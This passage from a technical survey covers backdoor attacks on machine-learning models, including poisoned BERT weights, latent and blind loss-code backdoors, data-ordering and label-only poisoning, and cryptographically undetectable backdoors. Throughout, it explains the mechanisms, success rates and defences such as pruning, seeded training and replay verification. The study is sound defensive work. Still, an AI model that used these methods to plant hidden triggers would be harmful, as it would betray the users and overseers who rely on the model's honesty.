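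Suppose the insurer also fine-tunes a language model to sort claim letters into "pay" and "investigate". The model looks up each word in a table that holds the word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding be a single number *v*, and let the model add up the numbers of all the words in a letter. It converts the total *s* into a probability *p* that the answer is "pay":

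- *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

With *y* = 1 for letters labelled "pay" and *y* = 0 for the others, the standard loss gives this gradient for a word that occurs *n* times in the letter:

- ∂*L*/∂*v* = (*p* − *y*) · *n*

A letter labelled "pay" might consist of three words with the numbers 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The total is 0.2 and *p* is about 0.55, so the gradient for each word is −0.45. At a learning rate of 0.1, each number rises by 0.045. If the publisher had given the number 8 to a rare word that is not in the letter, then *n* = 0 for that word, so its gradient is −0.45 × 0 = 0 and its number stays at 8. It will still be 8 after a million letters if none of them contains the word. Later, somebody sends a letter whose words add up to −3. The model gives it a 5% probability of "pay", but adding the rare word raises the total to 5 and the probability to above 99%.

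A real language model has many layers above the embedding table, and fine-tuning changes them because the clean letters pass through them too. The planted embedding stays the same, but the later layers may stop responding to it as the attacker intended. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier while training on something else. Whether a backdoor survives depends on how much the network forgets.

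Experiments support both parts of the explanation. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) showed that an attacker can backdoor a text classifier by changing the embedding of a single word, with or without data from the victim's task. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) varied how much the trigger words differed from the words in the fine-tuning data. Words that occurred in the data made much worse triggers, with an attack success rate below 20% on a spam-detection task. On average, the attack worked better when the trigger's embedding was less similar to those of words in the data.

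### Latent backdoors

Yao and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, designed a backdoor that does nothing until the customer's own training completes it. The attacker picks a target that the base model does not recognise but that a later customer will probably add, such as a particular employee in a face-recognition system. The attacker collects a few pictures of the target and temporarily retrains the base model on a task that includes it. The next step is to compute a trigger pattern and adjust the parameters until any picture with the trigger looks like the target inside the network. If *h* stands for the values at a chosen internal layer, the attacker wants:

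- *h*(any picture with the trigger) ≈ *h*(a real picture of the target)

Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, so the published model has no class for the target.

The customer then adds the target as a class and trains the later layers to recognise it from the values *h* supplies. Pictures with the trigger produce nearly the same values as pictures of the target, so the later layers give both the same answer, however the customer trains those layers. The better the customer's model recognises the target, the more reliably the trigger works.

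Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using triggers that covered 4% of the picture. The last column compares the customer's model with one built from a clean base model.

| Base model → customer's model | Success rate, 3–50 pictures of the target | Success rate, one picture | Clean accuracy, backdoored / clean base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 → digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% / 96.0% |
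| German → US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% / 84.7% |
| Celebrities' faces → other public figures | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% / 97.4% |
| Celebrities' faces → irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% / 90.4% |

Only the face model lost accuracy, by 5.6 points.

Because the attacker's pictures in these tests came from the same collection as the customer's, Yao and colleagues repeated the attack with pictures from elsewhere. It succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photographs of stop signs and 90.8% of the time with irises cropped from photographs found online. They also imagined an attacker who wants to impersonate a future US president and prepares the base model before the election. With ten online pictures of one politician, the attack worked 99.8% of the time. An attacker unsure who would win could target several politicians at once, and the success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three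 but fell to 60% for nine. Yao and colleagues suggest that the attacker might promote the model publicly or use an insider to alter a copy already online.

The attacker has to compute a trigger pattern for the target, because arbitrary patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs. The attacker must also guess which class the customer will add. A publisher could easily guess that some insurer will want a class for write-offs and collect photographs of wrecked cars. But wrecked cars look less alike than pictures of one face or one kind of sign, and the experiments do not show whether the attack would work on a class that varied.

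Neural Cleanse searches, for each output class, for a small patch that makes the model predict that class. It cannot find the backdoor this way in the published model, which lacks the backdoor's target class. Yao and colleagues instead ran it on the customer's finished model and concluded that it failed, because the patch it reconstructed differed greatly from the real trigger. This mismatch alone does not establish failure, since reconstructed patches in the original Neural Cleanse experiments often looked wrong too and still helped to disable the backdoor.

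### Poisoning a language model before its users fine-tune it

People who fine-tune a language model such as BERT usually update all its parameters, so an attacker cannot count on frozen layers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, treated this as a conflict between two objectives. The attacker wants a low loss *L*_P on inputs with the trigger, measured after the victim has fine-tuned the model. The victim knows nothing of this and reduces the loss *L*_FT on clean data. One step of the victim's training changes the attacker's loss by approximately:

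- change in *L*_P ≈ −*η* · ( ∇*L*_P · ∇*L*_FT )

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of gradients of all the parameters, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a model has two parameters, and the attacker's gradients are (2, −1) and the victim's are (−1, 1), the product is −2 − 1 = −3. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker's loss therefore rises by 0.03 and the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If both parameters belonged to the embedding of a word missing from the victim's data, the victim's gradients would be (0, 0) and the step would not change the backdoor.

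Kurita and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training whenever this product was negative, which favours parameters at which the victim's training does little harm to the backdoor. They also chose rare words as triggers and initialised their embeddings to resemble those of words typical of the target class. The attacker did not know the victim's training settings. In some tests the attacker had the victim's dataset, which may be public, and in others only a public dataset for a similar task.

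In the tests, the attack aimed to make the model label film reviews "positive", offensive posts "not toxic" and emails "not spam". The clean score is accuracy for the reviews and an F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, for the other two. The last column shows the results when the victim multiplied the learning rate by 2.5 and updated the model after every 8 examples instead of 32.

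| Task | Attacker's data | Attack success rate | Clean score (unpoisoned model) | Success rate with faster training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Victim's own | 100% | 92.3 (92.9) | 63.1% |
| Film reviews | Similar | 100% | 92.2–92.4 (92.9) | 50.0–55.8% |
| Toxicity | Victim's own | 100% | 79.3 (80.2) | 100% |
| Toxicity | Similar | 96.7–100% | 80.7–80.9 (80.2) | 81.7–91.3% |
| Spam | Victim's own | 57.8% | 98.8 (99.0) | Not reported |
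| Spam | Similar | 60.5% | 68.8 (99.0) | Not reported |

The penalty mattered most when the attacker lacked the victim's data. When the attacker used one substitute dataset in place of the film reviews, ordinary training on poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 14.5% and reduced clean accuracy to 83.1%. Adding the penalty raised the success rate to 99.8% and clean accuracy to 92.7%.

Triggers were less effective at disguising spam. Kurita and colleagues suspect this is because spam emails contain obvious signs, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers, that a trigger has trouble outweighing. The attack used 30 trigger words per spam example, compared with one per film review, though the spam examples were chains of several emails. When the attacker had only a similar dataset, the model's score on clean examples fell so far that any user who tested it would have rejected it.

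A trigger can also be a meaningful word. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers for a positive verdict and again reached a 100% success rate, with 92% accuracy on clean text. A company could use such a backdoor to make other people's sentiment-analysis tools favour it, since its name would appear in texts without an attacker having to insert it.

"Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models" recommends two defences, which are checking the file's checksum and scanning the model for suspicious words. To scan the model, the defender adds each word in the vocabulary to a sample of texts, records how often it changes the model's answer to a given class, and compares that rate with how common the word is in ordinary writing. A rare word that nearly always changes the answer is probably a trigger. The triggers stood out from other rare words in the film-review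 and toxicity models, but were harder to see in the spam model, where the attack was weaker.

Kurita and colleagues expected triggers made of several words to defeat this scan. Li, Song and colleagues built such triggers in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) by training the model to respond to two rare words together and to ignore either one alone. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, so scanning every pair the same way would take roughly 15,000 times as long as scanning single words.

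### Attacks that need no knowledge of the victim's task

The attack by Yao and colleagues required the attacker to guess one of the victim's classes, and the attack by Kurita and colleagues required data for a similar task. Zhang and colleagues removed both requirements with NeuBA, an attack that works without knowledge of the victim's task, classes or data.

A pre-trained model used for classification turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the victim's new output layer chooses a class from the representation alone. In NeuBA, the attacker trains the model during pre-training to produce the same representation for every input that contains a certain trigger. The victim's output layer therefore assigns all of these inputs to the same class.

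The attacker cannot choose in advance which class a trigger will produce, because that depends partly on the random initial weights of the victim's output layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with very different representations, hoping to have at least one for each class. A real attacker would have to test the triggers on the finished system to find one that produces the desired class.

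The attack's success rate on BERT was between 91.9% and 100% after fine-tuning on film reviews, toxicity and spam, and the model's clean scores stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned model's. On two image models, the success rate was 100% for every class on three tasks. But Zhang and colleagues counted only the best trigger for each class, and every task had only two classes. The attack would be hard to use on a task with more classes than triggers. It also worked less well on an image model with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network. In two of the three tasks, all six triggers led to the same class.

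*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) gave the attacker more control but required some knowledge. The attacker chooses the target class and needs at least one picture of it, but has no access to the victim's data or training. The attack targets image encoders, which produce representations for other people's classifiers. In one test, an encoder trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles passed its backdoor to a traffic-sign classifier, where the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The paper also reports high success rates with encoders published by Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's encoder can classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions of the classes, in which case the victim does no training that could weaken the backdoor.

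### How well the advice of the time worked

Customers worried about a downloaded model could retrain more of its layers, use a higher learning rate or prune idle neurons. Retraining more layers was very effective against latent backdoors. Yao and colleagues planted one at layer 14 of a 16-layer face model, and its success rate fell to 0% when the customer retrained any earlier layer. But the customer does not know which layer the attacker chose, and retraining many layers on a small dataset reduces accuracy. Yao and colleagues suggest that customers attack their own copy to find the earliest layer where the backdoor works, and retrain from there. An attacker with more data and computing power might still plant a working backdoor at an earlier layer.

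The attacks on BERT succeeded even though the victim retrained every layer. In their 2021 paper on layerwise poisoning, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers of such a model. To make the backdoor more durable, they trained every layer, not just the last, to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning, the early layers still responded strongly, while the response in the top few layers had faded.

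Li and colleagues' method also held up better against a high learning rate. On film reviews, it succeeded 56.5% of the time when the learning rate was five times the attacker's, compared with 18.0% for the penalty method of Kurita and colleagues. An unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer 8.9% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer attack's advantage, because Li and colleagues tested the older one without the specially chosen starting embeddings that had made it more resilient. The higher learning rate did help as a defence, since 56.5% is far below the 100% that the older attack achieved at the normal rate.

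Training at a higher learning rate can weaken a backdoor, but it can also reduce the model's accuracy. Kurita and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of even an unpoisoned film-review model from 92.9% to 90.9%, and that it made training fail on the spam task. It also did little against their toxicity backdoor, which still worked at least 81.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that higher rates weakened NeuBA considerably in BERT but had less effect in an image model.

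Fine-pruning worked much better against some attacks than others. When Yao and colleagues tried it on the latent backdoor in the face model, the attack's success rate began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons, and they judged the eventual loss of accuracy too great for practical use. Zhang and colleagues compared three defences against NeuBA and found that pruning worked best. In BERT, it reduced the attack's success rate to between 2.0% and 12.5% for five of the six classes and to 44.6% for the sixth, while clean scores fell by at most 1.2 points. In an image model, one class of household waste remained vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 82.1%.

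Another of the three defences was to reset the top of the network to random values before fine-tuning. It worked unevenly on BERT and hardly at all on the image model.

Zhang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 60% of BERT's neurons and reported results for the proportion that best resisted the attack without hurting performance on clean inputs. The insurer could not choose the proportion this way without knowing the triggers, so it would have to guess when it had pruned enough.

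## Staff who control the training run, 2020–2022

An engineer who retrains a model can plant a backdoor without changing the stored examples or their labels. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers did this by changing the code that computes the loss, choosing which clean examples to train on and when, or manipulating the random numbers used in training. Activation clustering and spectral signatures search the training data for poisoned examples, so they can't detect these attacks.

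### A change to the loss code

Training code processes examples in small groups called batches. It computes the loss for each batch and passes it to the optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the loss computation. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. An outside contributor to a shared code library could carry it out, and the insurer's training engineer, who sees all three, could do so more easily.

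The altered code computes the ordinary loss for each batch. It then makes temporary copies of the examples, adds the trigger, gives the copies the attacker's label and computes a second loss on them. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

- ℓ = *α*₀ · ℓ_main + *α*₁ · ℓ_backdoor

If the ordinary loss is 0.4, the backdoor loss is 2.0 and their respective weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the code returns 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88. The optimiser reduces this number like any other loss, so the model learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor. A blind attacker cannot know which loss weights will work, so the code calculates them during training from the gradients of the two losses. The backdoored copies of the training inputs exist only in memory, and the stored dataset never changes.

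| Main task | Trigger and planted behaviour | Main-task accuracy, clean / backdoored model | Accuracy on planted task, clean / backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Pixel pattern gives one fixed class | 65.3% / 65.3% | 0% / 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | Single pixel gives one fixed class | 69.1% / 68.9% | 0% / 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | Physical object gives one fixed class | 69.1% / 68.7% | 0% / 99% |
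| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns make the model add or multiply the digits | 95.8% / 96.0% | 1–10% / 95% |
| Count faces | Single pixel makes the model identify four people | 87.3% / 86.9% | 4% / 62% |
| Judge film reviews | A person's name gives "positive" | 91.4% / 91.3% | 53% / 98% |

A backdoor can do more than cause a wrong answer. Somebody might install the face-counting model to measure how busy a room is, and the attacker could use its backdoor to find out who is there. The film-review backdoor needs no action from the attacker after training, since other people's reviews will mention the name that triggers it.

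The attacker can add a third loss that penalises the signs a particular detector uses to identify a backdoor. Neural Cleanse reconstructs small triggers, and the added loss made its reconstructed patch larger than the one for a clean model. Main-task accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also defeated a detector that examines which part of an image the model relies on, and a training method that limits the influence of unusual examples. They argue that the other defences of the time would fail in similar ways, but they did not test each one.

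The extra computation takes time and memory, but the owner can notice this only by knowing how much a normal run uses. The attacker can also reduce the overhead by altering a tenth of the batches or waiting until training is nearly finished. The insurer repeats much the same run every month, so it has a better baseline than most owners.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a more direct check based on the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. The attack's second loss requires another pass through the model, which adds branches to the graph. An expert builds, inspects and signs the correct graph once. The training program then compares its own graph with the signed one at every step, because the attack can work even when it alters only some steps.

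The check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the signed graph. This is reasonable for an outside contributor, but an engineer who runs the whole job could switch off the check or change the parameters through the optimiser.

### Clean examples in a chosen order

Training normally draws its batches at random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied an attacker who decides the order instead. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training procedure.)

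Batch order affects the final model, even when the data is the same, because each training step starts where the previous one ended. For example, a model might have one parameter *θ* that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two batches whose gradients are *θ* − 1 and 3(*θ* + 1). If the model trains on the first batch and then the second, *θ* moves to 0.1 and then to −0.23. In the opposite order, *θ* moves to −0.3 and then to −0.17.

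An attacker could hide the code that reorders the training data in the sampling software, the storage system or the operating system, and it doesn't need access to the model. Shumailov and colleagues trained a smaller substitute model on the same batches and used its losses to decide the order. On CIFAR-10, rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and regrouping individual images across batches left the model little better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches barely affected a news classifier's accuracy. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because any accuracy test would reveal the damage.

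To plant a backdoor, the researchers had to choose which images to train on, as well as their order. They worked out what gradient a batch of triggered images would produce, then searched for clean images that together produced a similar one. Some images may therefore appear several times and others not at all. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where a model without a backdoor assigns about 10% of triggered images to the target class by chance.

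| What the model trained on | Clean accuracy | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen clean images | 79.6% | 10.9% |
| Images with the trigger added | 73.3% | 99.7% |
| Chosen clean images; attacker sees the model; trigger over the whole image | 78.5% | 91.0% (± 13.0) |
| The same trigger; attacker uses a substitute model | 80.2% | 56.3% (± 19.6) |
| Chosen clean images; attacker sees the model; trigger of white lines | 78.0% | 33.9% (± 7.4) |

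The success rate depends heavily on the trigger and varies between target classes, so the attack is much less dependable than ordinary poisoning. A training engineer has better odds, however, because they can see the model. A log of the examples in each batch would reveal the repeated images, but it would reveal a pure change of order only if somebody could compare it with the order the random number generator should have produced. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where their randomness came from.

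### Backdoors with a proof that nobody can detect them

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants. The researchers ask whether the bank could discover this by testing the classifier.

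Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h̃* one from the dishonest company. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*, the following difference is negligible:

- | P[ *A*(*h*) = "backdoored" ] − P[ *A*(*h̃*) = "backdoored" ] |

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. With query access, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. With full access, the tester also sees every parameter and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that undetectability with full access is the stronger guarantee, because the tester can still submit queries and detection is therefore easier.

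| Construction | Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Random Fourier features | Full | One hidden layer of cosine units with random, untrained weights | Certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Full | One hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative values | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard |

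In the signature construction, the company adds a second procedure that runs beside the classifier. It treats part of the input as a message and the rest as a possible digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the procedure overrides the classifier's answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing other people's altered applications does not help anyone create a new one. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the procedure from someone who reads the model, so an auditor with full access might notice it.

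The second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers. The classifier has the form:

- *h*(*x*) = sign Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos( 2π( *g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ ) )

The program draws the weights *g*ᵢ and the shifts *b*ᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker draws each *g*ᵢ so that its product with a secret key *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. For example, cos(2π · 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π · 0.6) is about −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the classification flips. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under the assumption in the table, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones. The backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input with and without the key can recover the key by subtraction.

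These theorems establish much less about ordinary deep networks. The full-access results cover a single hidden layer with random weights, whereas training a deep network changes the weights in all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave open whether these two backdoors can survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 work did not test the full-access constructions on any real architecture.

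"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent no longer changes it. A backdoor triggered by a digital signature would survive any amount of fine-tuning in such a network. But a customer who fine-tuned the network for a new task would probably notice, because it would learn nothing.

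Researchers have since tried to cover more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends full-access undetectability by scrambling the model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee, that no test could detect the backdoor even with unlimited computing power. Relying on the narrow scope of the 2022 theorems for long would be unwise.

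Unlike staff who control the training run, a labeller cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes this argument for backdoors that reach the model only through the labels of its training examples. If a model can learn the attacker's trigger rule from 500 labelled examples, a defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for an easy secret rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one.

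The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples with the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. It also doesn't cover rigged random numbers or handwritten parameters, both of which a training engineer can use.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if detection fails, a defender might still be able to make the backdoor useless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same answer, whatever the attacker did to the model. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's change to the input is. More noise also makes the model less accurate, since noise strong enough to hide a sticker on a car might also hide the dents.

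In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed methods that also need only query access and rely on known properties of the true answers. They drew on random self-reducibility, a property that lets one work out the answer for a given input from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the true function satisfies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for every *r*. The defender picks *r* at random, queries the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* has no effect. This defense requires a known rule of this kind, and none is known for photographs of damaged cars.

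*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With realistic limits on computing power, defending a class of functions can be easier than learning it, but defence is impossible when the class is complex enough to support obfuscation.

### Insiders with explanation tools

Most insiders have less access. *Adversarial Training for Mitigating Insider-Driven XAI-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Gayathri, Sajjanhar and Xiang, 2025) studies an employee who can alter training data and labels but cannot see the model or its training run. The employee trains a substitute model and applies SHAP, an explainable AI (XAI) tool that calculates how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction. As in the 2021 attack on malware detectors, the employee builds the trigger from the features that push the prediction most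 strongly towards "harmless", but here the poisoned records carry false labels.

Gayathri and colleagues tested a data-poisoning attack on a system for spotting malicious employees. They used two versions of a standard benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, one with about 330,000 records of staff activity and the other with about 1.05 million. Fewer than 1,000 records in each were malicious. The attack success rate was between 82% and 100% across six types of model, and it stopped rising once poisoned records made up about 35% of the target class's training data.

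Gayathri and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that training on additional synthetic records considerably reduces the attack. They report one success rate per model, with no comparison with and without the defence. The F-score also fell by up to 0.35 in some combinations, a drop that an ordinary test could catch, although they describe the backdoor as almost invisible in clean performance. The experiments cover only tabular data from one benchmark.

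### Controls on the training run

| Control | What it can expose or prevent | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Altered loss code | Skilled time for every change | Running a different version from the one under review |
| Random seeds from outside the team | Chosen order, rigged starting weights | Very little | Code that ignores the seed |
| Replaying the run | Swapped model file, unrecorded data, edited parameters | Up to the full cost of training, plus storage | Reusing the altered code; changes within hardware noise |
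| Retraining by a second team | Tampering by one team | A second run and separate staff | Shared data, code or base model |
| Proof-of-training-data | A false account of the training data | From 1.3% of the original computing, plus any replayed segments | Small additions; small edits to parameters |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that popular training libraries tested only whether the loss had the right dimensions, not whether its value was correct. They considered manual review the only defence in use against malicious code in such libraries. A reviewer who understands the loss function should be able to see that the code computes a second loss. Review helps little if the engineer can launch the job from a private copy of the code, so companies combine it with approval rules and logs.

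A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Recording the seed makes the order of the training data and the starting weights reproducible, but it doesn't protect against an engineer who chose the seed or replaced the generator. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it jointly so that it is secure if at least one of them is honest. They also discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed the agreed procedure, but producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

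Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the data itself. With *H* as a public hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ as the examples and *r* as a number the trainer picks, the rule is:

- seed = *H*( *H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r* )

Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated seed, and therefore a different order and different starting weights. A verifier can recompute all three from the data. If the insurer used such a rule with a trusted generator, the verifier would notice if an engineer substituted specially prepared starting weights.

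The trainer also hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can take one checkpoint, repeat the next segment of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original run, which may be acceptable for the insurer's small classifier but not for a large language model.

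Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computation. A model does unusually well on examples it was just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier measures this effect for 1% of the examples in each segment and checks that it peaks at the right checkpoint. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, the test exposed invented checkpoints and missing data. It did not expose added data, because the verifier cannot test examples it has never seen. The test also cannot detect a changed order within a segment.

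Replaying a segment exposed additions as small as 5% extra data in one of 18 segments, or about 0.3% of the run. The face-recognition attack of 2017 needed only about 0.01%. If an insider tampers with one segment and the verifier replays two at random, the chance of picking the altered one is 2 in 18. A large addition makes the parameters jump, which shows the verifier where to look, but a small one may not. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist before training begins.

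A second team can avoid rerunning malicious code by writing its own. The insurer could then run both models on every claim and send disagreements to a person. A backdoor in only one model would show up when somebody used it, although comparing the models on ordinary photographs would not reveal it. Two models without backdoors, each 94% accurate, can disagree on up to 12% of photographs, so staff would have to review many claims by hand.

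Both models would still share any poisoned labels and any backdoor in the downloaded base model or the network's design. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys attacks that build malicious logic into the connections between layers. This logic survives retraining and even a complete reset of the parameters, so someone has to find it in the design and remove it.

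## Labelling teams and human raters, from 2023

Labellers pose a risk even to a company that has a second team retrain its models, because both teams train on the same false labels. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing only the labels. Before 2023, researchers generally believed that controlling the labels was not enough to plant one, because a labeller cannot add a trigger to the images. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor in a chatbot by acting as a dishonest rater of its answers.

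### Changing only the labels

Like the data-ordering backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues, the attack uses ordinary pictures to move the parameters in nearly the same direction as pictures with a trigger would, but it does this by giving the pictures false labels.

Jha and colleagues call their method for finding such pictures FLIP. The attacker first trains a private model on images that do contain the trigger, and saves copies of it along the way. Starting from a saved copy with parameters *θ*, the attacker takes one training step on a batch with triggered images, which gives *θ*₁, and another on the same batch with clean images and altered labels, which gives *θ*₂. The attacker then adjusts the labels to make this ratio as small as possible:

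- ‖ *θ*₁ − *θ*₂ ‖² / ‖ *θ*₁ − *θ* ‖²

If a single parameter starts at 0 and moves to 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. At this stage each label is a mixture of classes. The attacker ranks the images by how strongly the mixture favours a wrong class over the right one, then changes the real labels of the highest-ranked images.

The main tests used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the trigger was meant to make the model classify trucks as deer. The table gives the attack success rate for different numbers of false labels.

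| Victim's model, trigger and attacker's access | 150 labels | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, patches in the corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Small network, faint pattern over the image | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| The same, attacker has 40% of the images | 10.2% | 28.7% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| The same, attacker has 20% of the images | 6.3% | 7.2% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
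| Much larger network, faint pattern | 2.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| Small network, three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With the faint pattern and 1,000 false labels, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%.

The attack's success depends heavily on which images are relabelled. When Jha and colleagues relabelled 1,000 trucks at random, the success rate was only 16.2%, and choosing the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger raised it to just 17.9%. Relabelling all 5,000 trucks in CIFAR-10's training set raised it to about 95%, but the model then learned to classify every truck as a deer, and its clean accuracy fell by more than nine points.

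The attacker needs the pictures in advance, and having only some of them weakens the attack more than guessing wrong about the victim's network or training settings. With 1,500 false labels, an attack designed for one network still had a 98.0% success rate on another. The insurer's classifier is closer to a different test, in which the victim trained only the last layer of a large pre-trained network. The success rate in that test was 40.2% with the same number of false labels.

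Some companies use a model as the labeller. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which can spread confidence over several classes. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor passed on this way succeeded only 0.2% of the time in the new model. They then adapted FLIP to these graded labels, and the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time even when each label was four-fifths the true class and one-fifth the attacker's mixture. Checking only the top class of each label would have revealed no errors.

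A simpler attack uses a feature that the photographs already contain. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a dishonest labelling company picks such a feature and gives false labels to some of the images that have it. At the insurer, a labeller could record lightly damaged cars with a roof rack as write-offs. The labeller needs no computing and no accomplice to send in doctored photographs. But roof racks are common, so an honestly labelled test set would reveal the backdoor. A rarer feature is safer for the attacker but leaves the labeller fewer photographs to mislabel.

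### Checking labels with a network that never saw them

Jha and colleagues tested three defences against the attack that used 1,000 false labels and the faint pattern. The attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time after activation clustering and 98.4% after a method based on spectral signatures. SPECTRE, a later, related method that uses statistics less sensitive to outliers, reduced the success rate to 1.3%.

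These methods look for poison inside a model that has already learned the false labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested whether this is why the methods struggle. They reproduced FLIP with 1,500 false labels and the faint pattern, and the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. With a corner patch, it succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with the published 99.9%. Some of that gap may be because their patch changed nine pixels, while the original covered all four corners.

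One of their checks compares each image with the *k* images most similar to it:

- *d* = (number of the *k* neighbours with a different label) / *k*

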